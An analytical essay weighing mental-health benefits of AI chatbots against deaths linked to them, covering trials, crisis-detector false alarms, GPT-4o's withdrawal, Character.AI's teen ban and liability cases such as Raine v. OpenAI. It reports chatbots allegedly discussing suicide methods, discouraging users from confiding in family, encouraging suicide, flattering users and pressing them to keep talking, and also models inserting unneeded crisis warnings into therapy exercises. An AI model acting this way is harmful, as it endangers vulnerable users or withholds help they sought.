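Benefits are harder to count than deaths, because no medical examiner records a suicide that didn't happen. To measure benefits, researchers need to know how users would have fared without the assistant. The best method is a randomised trial with a group that uses no chatbot. Trials in which everyone uses a chatbot can only compare one kind of use with another. Follow-up surveys and testimony are weaker still, since people who keep using a chatbot may differ from those who stop, and testimony comes only from people who are alive and willing to talk. By this ranking, the best evidence is about apps built for mental health, and there is much less evidence on ChatGPT and its rivals.

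### Apps built for mental health

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines an AI conversational agent with a mood diary and exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. A randomly chosen half of the 1,964 participants, all Mexican women with mild to severe distress, got free access at once, and the rest waited six months. Over those six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a woman from the middle of the group to ahead of about 61% of it. In the follow-up surveys, 50% of the women offered the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting.

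The women used the app for only about four hours, and by the last week only 10% were still opening it, but most of the improvement remained. When the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six, use rose by 39% with no extra benefit. For this app at least, the amount of use was a poor guide to how much good it did, which is another reason not to treat Altman's user count as a measure of benefit.

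The women knew whether they had the app and rated their own symptoms, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To check for this, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset what the study was meant to show, and this didn't increase the effect. That is reassuring, but women on the waiting list may still have felt worse because they had to wait.

Severe depression was 27% less common among women with access to the app, so it doesn't seem to have made a few people much worse while helping the average user. But even this trial was far too small to measure an effect on suicide. At the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, we would expect 0.04 suicides among 982 women in six months, and fewer than one even if their risk were ten times as high.

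Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot its developers built using expert dialogues between therapists and patients. They enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, reports that 106 received the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list. Therabot users' symptoms improved more than those of the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. But staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot supervised by staff, and people who use ChatGPT at home don't have that supervision.

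A waiting list is also a weak comparison. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a more demanding one, in which university students using an AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy.

Not every purpose-built app has reduced symptoms. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 486 American students either an app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported slightly better mood and less loneliness, but their depression and anxiety had not changed significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

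Reviews that pool many trials find a moderate average effect on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, and no effect on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports 0.46 across 11 trials, but with an interval that includes zero. Much of this evidence concerns older technology. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in young people, the most reliable results came from chatbots that choose among stored replies. Generative chatbots, which compose their own replies as ChatGPT does, had no statistically significant effect in a separate analysis.

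### Trials of general-purpose assistants

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a small trial that assigned 44 adults to a therapy app, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no treatment. The ChatGPT group was told to talk to it three times a week, as if to a therapist. After three weeks, depression had fallen by 0.44 standard deviations more in the ChatGPT group than in the untreated group, and by 0.47 more in the therapy app group. The trial found no significant difference between the app and ChatGPT.

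This result is encouraging but fragile. ChatGPT had no significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. Testing four outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, and a common correction would require a P value of .0125 or less. ChatGPT's was .02, and Kuta treated that comparison as exploratory and didn't correct it. The trial also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

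Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, found that their specialised counselling bot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days. So we can't assume that results from purpose-built apps carry over to general-purpose assistants.

Larger trials have been less favourable. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About three-quarters of those who got advice said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later their measured well-being was no higher than the control group's. Since both groups used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either did better than people who used none.

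*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 981 ChatGPT users, has the same limitation. Over four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group that went without ChatGPT, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, but this could be an effect of ChatGPT or lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend most of their waking hours with an assistant.

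### Companionship

If assistants relieve loneliness, the benefit could be very large, because so many people are lonely. Longer studies of AI companionship have so far not shown that they do. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day with either Replika or word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships after 21 days.

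Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a Llama model to make it warmer or colder. About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 talked to it once. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank by more than half, even as people became sadder each week about ending the conversations. The researchers describe this as "wanting" growing while "liking" declines, as happens with some addictions.

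*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their chatbots had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people in person. The association was small, and unhappiness could equally have kept people on the app.

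Most of these participants talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a 28-day ChatGPT trial. If that conclusion is right, trials may understate the benefit to people who seek out a chatbot, and surveys of those people will overstate the benefit to everyone else.

| Trial | General-purpose assistant? | Group without a chatbot? | Main result |
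|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | No, Mindsurf | Yes | Mental health 0.29 standard deviations better over six months |
| Heinz and colleagues | No, Therabot | Yes | Symptoms fell more than on a waiting list |
| Cachia and colleagues | No, Flourish | Yes | Slightly better well-being, no change in depression or anxiety |
| Guingrich and Graziano | No, Replika | Yes | No overall effect on social health |
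| Kuta | Yes, ChatGPT | Yes | Less depression on one scale, nothing significant on three other measures |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, ChatGPT as a comparison | Yes | ChatGPT helped less than a counselling bot |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes, GPT-4o | No | Advice no better than a chat about hobbies |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, ChatGPT | No | Can't show whether ChatGPT helped |
| Kirk and colleagues | Partly, an altered Llama model | No, one conversation instead | No discernible benefit from a month of use |

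### What users say

Users are far more positive. *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (Omary and Huddleston, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a survey of over 1,000 adolescents and young adults. Thirteen percent had used a chatbot for mental health support, and more than 90% of those had found it helpful. Their answers are worth taking seriously, but they don't show that chatbots helped more than whatever users would have done instead, and the people who followed GPT-4o's advice might well have called it helpful too.

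*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. About 75% of participants said AI often helped, and 3% said it often did harm. Those with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm, including chatbots that discouraged them from talking to other people. Overall, 107 participants considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from urges to harm or kill themselves, and 61% of these said it often did. AI may have saved some of their lives, but the survey could not include people who had used it for support and died by suicide.

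The most quoted testimony comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that the researchers recruited people by email from a list of users and required at least a month's use. This left out anyone who had quit within weeks or had died. 404 Media also found users posting screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide.

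Thirty people is 3% of the sample, but that share doesn't apply to other chatbots. Three percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 36 million people, or 50 times the number who die by suicide worldwide each year. The Replika users were also lonelier than most. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 90% of them were lonely, against 53% of comparable students. And by Litman's estimate for people at high risk, only about one of the 30 would have died within a couple of years without Replika, unless they were in unusually acute danger. Saving even one life among 1,006 users would be remarkable, but a survey can't establish that this happened.

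### Health information and money

Most people use an assistant for mundane things, but their health questions could still matter a lot, because a good answer may send someone to hospital in time. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorts real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South into categories such as general health information, symptoms and emotional well-being. Researchers can learn from such records what people want to know, but to measure the benefit they would also have to find out who then saw a doctor, who stayed at home, and whether those were the right decisions.

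MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports economist Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI's advice would move people closer to the saving and investing that standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income. This is evidence about the quality of the advice, which people would still have to follow to benefit.

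Economists can try to measure all of these gains at once by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give up a free product for a while. If a user would give up an assistant for a month for $10 but not for $9, it is worth about $10 a month to them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls such methods a major advance, because official statistics miss much of the value of free products, but warns that they take people's preferences at face value even if a product has manipulated them. This is a serious problem for assistants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the model without becoming any better off. Such users might demand more money to give it up, which an economist would record as a larger benefit.

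Estimates of the monetary value of health benefits vary widely depending on what an analyst includes. Angelucci and colleagues estimated that six months of Mindsurf cost about $6 per woman and saved $35 in missed work, so the benefit was roughly six times the cost. When they added the reduction in depression, valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit rose to 400 times the cost.

### Could the lives saved outnumber the deaths?

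Omary and Huddleston oppose the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from companion chatbots. They argue that many people with mental illness never seek professional help, and that a chatbot may be the most reliable support some of them have. For every suicide or psychosis linked to AI, they write, "there may be dozens of unobserved positive outcomes". The bill, which is meant to save lives, might therefore lead to some deaths.

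Lawsuits and news stories leave out the people whom chatbots helped, and nobody knows how many lives chatbots have saved. A "positive outcome" could be anything from a prevented suicide to a slightly better evening. There are very probably dozens of good conversations for every death, but that doesn't show that chatbots save dozens of lives, or even one, for every death.

Deaths to which a chatbot contributed can go unnoticed, just as the people it helped can. Without knowing how many of each are missing, we can't tell whether a full count would show more benefit or more harm. The Replika survey is also poor evidence for judging the GUARD Act, because every student surveyed was an adult and the Act would still allow adults to use Replika.

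Their other argument is that American suicide rates rose from about 2000, before chatbots existed, and fell modestly after 2018 as generative AI spread. If chatbots were an important cause of adolescent suicide, they say, "the curves should have moved together". But OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, so the first four years of that period provide no evidence about its effect on suicide.

An important effect could also be too small to see in the national suicide rate. Suppose that 13% of young people use a chatbot for support, as in the survey, and that it raises their risk of suicide by 10%. If their risk was otherwise average, the overall rate for young people would rise by 1.3%, or fall by the same amount if the chatbot instead lowered their risk by 10%. The American rate rose by nearly 2% a year for 18 years for other reasons, so either change could easily go unnoticed. The trend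 is decent evidence that chatbots haven't caused a huge wave of suicides, but it doesn't show that they have saved anyone.

I read the article as a good case for measuring what young people would lose from a ban before imposing one, but not as evidence that the loss would outweigh the gain.

### A benefit of $1.30 each

Suppose an assistant causes 100 deaths a year among a billion users, and take $13 million as an illustrative value per statistical life. The benefit needed to balance the deaths is:

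Break-even benefit per user = deaths per year × value per statistical life ÷ number of users

= 100 × $13 million ÷ 1 billion = $1.30 a year

At Mexico's minimum wage, which Angelucci and colleagues give as $17.23 a day, $1.30 is about 36 minutes' pay, so an assistant that saved its average user an hour a year would more than break even. The break-even benefit per user rises to $13 a year with 1,000 deaths and $130 with 10,000. If the average user valued the assistant at $10 a month, the total benefit would be $120 billion a year, enough to balance more than 9,000 deaths.

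Total benefits almost always outweigh the deaths in this calculation, because it divides the deaths among a billion people and most people who get nothing from a product stop using it. We hardly need better evidence of benefit to predict the result, which is much less informative than it seems because the same assistant would pass whether it killed 100 people a year or 9,000.

The sum also assumes that small gains to many people can outweigh deaths, which Scanlon and Voorhoeve deny. A version based on health might satisfy Voorhoeve. If each of the 100 people who die loses 50 healthy years, the total loss is 5,000 years. Angelucci and colleagues' figures imply that access to Mindsurf gave each woman an average of about 0.024 healthy years, or nearly nine days, mostly because 12 in every 100 avoided half a year of moderate depression. If about 210,000 people had the same average gain, their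 total gain would equal the loss from the deaths. A general-purpose assistant with a billion users could plausibly achieve this, since it would need to help only one in every 4,800 of them that much. But only one trial has compared ChatGPT with no treatment and reported its effect in detail, and it gave ChatGPT to just 60 people.

The average of $1.30 also does not show who bears the risk. If all 100 deaths fall among a million users in crisis, the break-even benefit for that group is $1,300 per person. Faster paperwork is unlikely to be worth that much to them, though relief from depression might be.

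A developer also can't use the total to decide which version of an assistant to release. Suppose users value the assistant at $120 a year each, and removing a safeguard doubles deaths from 100 to 200. The net benefit per user falls from $118.70 to $117.40, and the benefits are still 46 times the harm. To decide whether removing the safeguard was acceptable, the developer needs to compare the 100 extra deaths with whatever users gained from its removal.

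## How do developers set safeguards when most users are not at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Any safeguard for those users will also affect some of the other 99.85%, so a developer has to decide how many of them to inconvenience and how much.

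OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer figure than 0.15%. It warned that this estimate might change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when the conversations are so rare. Of 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.8 million people, most of whom aren't about to die. If about 108,000 users die by suicide each year, that is roughly 2,100 a week, or at most about one in 900 of the 1.8 million.

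OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### Twelve million false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.8 million and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both percentages are invented.

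| Users in one week | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1.62 million | 0.18 million | 1.8 million |
| Not at risk | 12 million | 1,186 million | 1,198 million |

Share of flags that are right = people rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 1.62 ÷ 13.6, or about 12%

The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary user in 100, but seven out of eight flags are still wrong because ordinary users far outnumber users at risk.

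Real detectors also raise many false alarms when few conversations involve risk. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested one on 600 conversations from Ash, a therapy app whose maker employs four of the six researchers. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six of the conversations. The detector flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so only 55% of its flags were right. If 0.15% of conversations had such content instead of 1%, only about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are too few to show that the detector catches nearly all such conversations, and its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

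Stamatis and colleagues counted conversations, but one person may have many in a week. If each ordinary ChatGPT user had ten that week, and the detector's errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 8% of these users, or 97 million people, at least once.

A developer can make the detector stricter. Suppose it then catches only 70% of people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else. False alarms fall from 12 million to 1.2 million, but the number of at-risk people it misses triples to 540,000. The looser setting catches 360,000 more people at risk and raises 10.8 million more false alarms, or 30 for each extra person caught. Across everyone it catches, the looser setting averages only about seven false alarms per person, so a developer who looks at that average will underestimate how many false alarms come with each extra person caught.

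### What a flag sets off

Whether 30 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. The drawbacks in this table are plausible, but researchers have measured few of them.

| Response | Cost to someone wrongly flagged | Danger to someone in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler tone or a hotline number | A moment's irritation | Feeling brushed off, if the chatbot keeps repeating it |
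| A switch to a more cautious model | An unfamiliar or slower conversation | Losing a listener they had opened up to |
| A message to a friend or parent | Embarrassment and loss of privacy | Confiding in nobody next time, or trouble at home |
| An ended conversation | No answer to their question | Being left alone |

Companies have chosen different responses. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, a flag on Anthropic's Claude brought up a banner with crisis resources, while Google's Gemini gave crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

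ChatGPT users can also name an adult for OpenAI to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may alert this person, and trained staff then review the case before any message goes out. The contact gets no transcript, and OpenAI concedes that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*). In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

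Human review removes many false alarms, but only if there are enough reviewers. At five minutes a case, 13.6 million flags a week would take about 32,000 people working 35 hours each. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages. A sensible developer would therefore use a loose threshold for mild responses and a much stricter one for anything that requires human review.

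A strict threshold misses people, though. OpenAI offers alerts to parents who link their account to their child's. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media found that some had been linked for longer. Over weeks of testing on other accounts, four alerts arrived. The tests don't show whether OpenAI set the threshold very high to avoid alarming parents needlessly or the feature just doesn't work well.

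When seven ordinary users are flagged for each person at risk, a response does more good than harm if it helps the person at risk more than seven times as much as it harms each of the others. Showing a hotline number probably meets this standard easily if it helps at all, and on Voorhoeve's view a moment's irritation wouldn't be weighed against a life.

When a safeguard has as little downside as a reminder to take a break, it makes little sense to wait for strong evidence. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested such reminders for people in very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small. The suggestion stalled for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

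If ending the conversation harms people in crisis, as some clinicians fear, a better detector would do more harm, because more of them would be cut off.

### What safeguards do for users

Most research on safeguards measures what chatbots write, not what happens to the people who read it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

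Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

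This doesn't show that the newer versions are more dangerous. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked about safety once the subject had changed. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it, a question that is a standard part of training for people who help others in a suicidal crisis. Nepal and colleagues say nobody has tested which approach makes people more likely to seek help. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a company's own app may add.

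The claim that hotline numbers drive people away rests mostly on users' accounts. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. But 60% took a constructive step, such as talking to a friend, contacting a professional or trying a coping exercise.

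The survey shows that repeated referrals can annoy people, but not that they put anyone off getting help. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and only four described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Even if the 53 were a random sample, finding no callers among them would be consistent with a true rate of about 5%. If 5% of the 1.62 million people in the example called, that would be 81,000 calls a week, and Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who do call. A developer who removed the helpline number because it seems not to work could lose a large benefit.

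Clinicians have other objections to a bare hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" isn't a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together to list warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) identified 274 cases in which models inserted crisis resources into therapy exercises where they didn't belong, such as deliberately revisiting a traumatic memory. Researchers counted the insertions, but the claim that they harm patients is a clinical judgement based on how the therapy is supposed to work. Gemini accounted for 139 cases and Claude Sonnet for two, so developers can apparently avoid most of these false alarms.

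Some tests suggest that a developer can improve safety without making a chatbot worse for users who are not at risk. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an added safety layer made two models less likely to miss or underreact to a crisis. It didn't make them overreact more often or reduce their rapport with the user.

OpenAI's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so it began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. These are the right two measurements for an incremental comparison, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rate of safe responses, so a 50% improvement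 could mean going from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

Even a low failure rate affects many people when millions use an assistant. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 2,000 messages and had one of the five, GPT-4o mini, grade all the replies. The best performer, a small version of GPT-5, gave harmful replies to 0.35% of the suicidal messages. At that rate, 1.8 million people each sending one such message a week would receive 6,300 harmful replies a week. Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. Those who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

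### Withdrawing GPT-4o, twice

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It announced the model's retirement in January 2026 and withdrew it in February. By then families had sued over deaths and delusions they blamed on ChatGPT. Bowen Wan's parents later brought a case specifically about GPT-4o.

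Some users described the loss as a bereavement. One, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), wrote that the change "was traumatic cause I lost my digital friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning.

OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm or suicide. Its experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5. We can't work out from this how many people the change protected, because the conversations weren't typical and nobody knows how often a bad answer leads to injury or death.

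OpenAI disclosed much less about benefits lost. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but it treated this as a risk to reduce and gave no separate figure for GPT-4o. It doesn't appear to have estimated how much better or worse off those users would be without the model.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and a third model through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI system score the replies out of ten. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's crisis-detection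 score fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

So the replacement wasn't clearly less empathetic than GPT-4o, and it was probably more alert to people in crisis. But the scores don't measure what losing GPT-4o meant to people who were attached to it, and an equally empathetic model may not have consoled them. Their strong protest is still only weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for them, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also grew attached to a model without becoming better off.

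OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o was an incremental change because users got GPT-5 in its place. If GPT-5 could do nearly everything GPT-4o did with fewer dangerous replies, the case for switching was strong, and the main harm was breaking users' attachment to GPT-4o. The company could have reduced that harm by giving more warning, as one user suggested in August by wishing for "a chance to say goodbye".

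Restoring the model for paying users resembles natalizumab's return in 2006 for patients who wanted it despite the danger, except that natalizumab came back under a restricted programme. A subscription does not exclude people in crisis, and the most attached users may be among those at greatest risk. OpenAI did add a safeguard by moving sensitive conversations to safer models. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post explaining that the system might switch models mid-chat when a conversation became emotional. This switching targets the danger well, but it takes the model away when an attached user may want it most.

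The final retirement looks like a judgement that even this arrangement wasn't worth keeping. We can't tell from it how OpenAI weighed users' attachment against deaths, because the company also faced lawsuits and would have saved money by no longer running an old model. No one seems to have followed the users who lost GPT-4o to find out whether they were better off a few months later.

### Character.AI and the other 666 teenagers

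In October 2025, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18. Keeman and Keeman describe the decision as a ban on all under-18s and report that it followed lawsuits alleging that the company's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

A rule based on age doesn't need a crisis detector, so it can protect a teenager who never mentions being in danger, but it also restricts everyone else that age. If 0.15% of Character.AI's teenagers showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the company took open-ended chat away from about 666 others for each one of them, compared with about seven false alarms for the imaginary detector. The real ratio may well be lower, because lonely or depressed teenagers may be more drawn to companion apps. The rule could also prevent other harms, such as dependence on a chatbot.

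Character.AI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the deaths it expected to prevent or of what its teenage users would lose. The case for the restriction is still stronger than the ratio suggests, because there is little evidence that companion chatbots make people better off, and on Voorhoeve's view no amount of lost entertainment could count against a child's death. Someone who believes in full aggregation would want to know how much the 666 enjoyed the chatbots and how many of them relied on them for support.

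Much also depends on what teenagers do instead. A teenager who goes back to friends may be much safer without Character.AI, but one who starts confiding in a different chatbot may not be. Some teenagers will claim to be adults. When Common Sense Media registered ChatGPT accounts with adult ages, OpenAI's age prediction never moved them to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13. Others may move to a general-purpose assistant, and in the same tests ChatGPT's teenage version failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary.

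## How do courts and lawmakers weigh benefits against deaths?

A developer can usually decide in private how much inconvenience a safeguard is worth, but a bereaved family can sue and make the developer defend that decision to a jury. American product-liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause, includes a test that weighs a product's benefits against its risks. In California, the company may have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

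### A loader without outriggers

California's test comes from an accident on a building site in 1970. Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator, was lifting lumber with a loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber hit him. His expert argued that the loader should have had seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers, which are arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. The maker's experts replied that the loader didn't need outriggers for its intended purpose, and that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous by slowing the operator's escape.

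The state's supreme court used the case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), to set out two tests, and a design is defective if it fails either. It fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if it caused the injury and its benefits don't outweigh the danger. Jurors applying the second test can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for consumers.

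Most of these factors involve an incremental comparison between two designs. A simplified version is:

A design is defective if harm prevented by the safer design > extra cost of the safer design + benefits users would lose

The loader could lift 5,000 pounds with or without outriggers, so its lifting power doesn't justify leaving them off. If a company could cite everything its product does for people in its defense, the makers of the most useful products would have the least reason to make them safe.

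Suppose a safeguard would prevent 20 deaths a year, cost $30 million to run and spoil 50 million conversations that users value at $1 each (these numbers are invented). At $13 million per statistical life, it would prevent $260 million of harm at a total cost of $80 million, so the assistant is defective without it. If it spoiled 500 million conversations, the total cost would be $530 million, and leaving it out would be defensible.

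Jurors don't have to assign a monetary value to anything, and the test is slightly broader than the formula. Tobriner's list of factors is open-ended, so a defence lawyer may still be able to cite a billion satisfied users. If no safer design is feasible, the only alternative may be to do without the product, and then its total benefit matters a great deal.

A safer design can also create new dangers. Tobriner cites an earlier case about a car's fuel tank, where the court recognised that moving the tank might prevent one explosion but cause more injuries in other, more common situations. An AI assistant designed to end every conversation about suicide could have the same flaw.

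Once the injured person has made an initial case that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner put this burden on the maker because it has most of the technical evidence about alternative designs. That reason applies even more strongly to OpenAI, which holds the conversations and can test one version of ChatGPT against another.

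A jury is still badly placed to make this comparison. It decides with hindsight about one person who was hurt, while the people whose conversations a safeguard would spoil aren't in the courtroom. The experiments on identified victims give only weak reason to expect that knowing a victim's name would bias jurors, but jurors could easily underestimate the safeguard's drawbacks because nobody has measured them.

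### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. Among other things, they asked the court to order OpenAI to automatically end conversations about suicide methods and to alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

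In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he'd had serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The risk factors matter because the burden of proof moves to OpenAI only if the family first shows that the design contributed to his death. But being at high risk already doesn't make a chatbot's influence less likely, because that depends on how much such conversations multiply the risk. The 100 referrals can support either side, since they show both that ChatGPT referred him elsewhere and that it kept detecting a problem while the conversations went on.

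The argument about terms of use looks weaker. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction on what consumers expect, covers products "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, misuse defeats a strict-liability claim completely only if the company proves that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI would probably struggle to call a teenager's conversations about suicide unforeseeable when it has a policy against them. A user's own negligence can reduce the damages under *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), but a jury may be reluctant to call a suicidal 16-year-old negligent.

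If the case reaches the comparison of designs, the result will depend largely on which feature the jury considers. A petition published with the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) lists five features that the families' lawyers say made users psychologically dependent on ChatGPT. The alternatives and drawbacks in this table are illustrations.

| Feature | Possible alternative | What other users might lose |
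|---|---|---|
| Memory of intimate details | Forget them, or keep only signs of danger | Not having to explain everything again |
| Humanlike shows of empathy | A plainer tone | Comfort when they are upset |
| Flattery and agreement | A model that disagrees when it should | The pleasure of hearing that they are right |
| Pressure to keep talking | Stop once the question is answered | Some useful follow-up suggestions |
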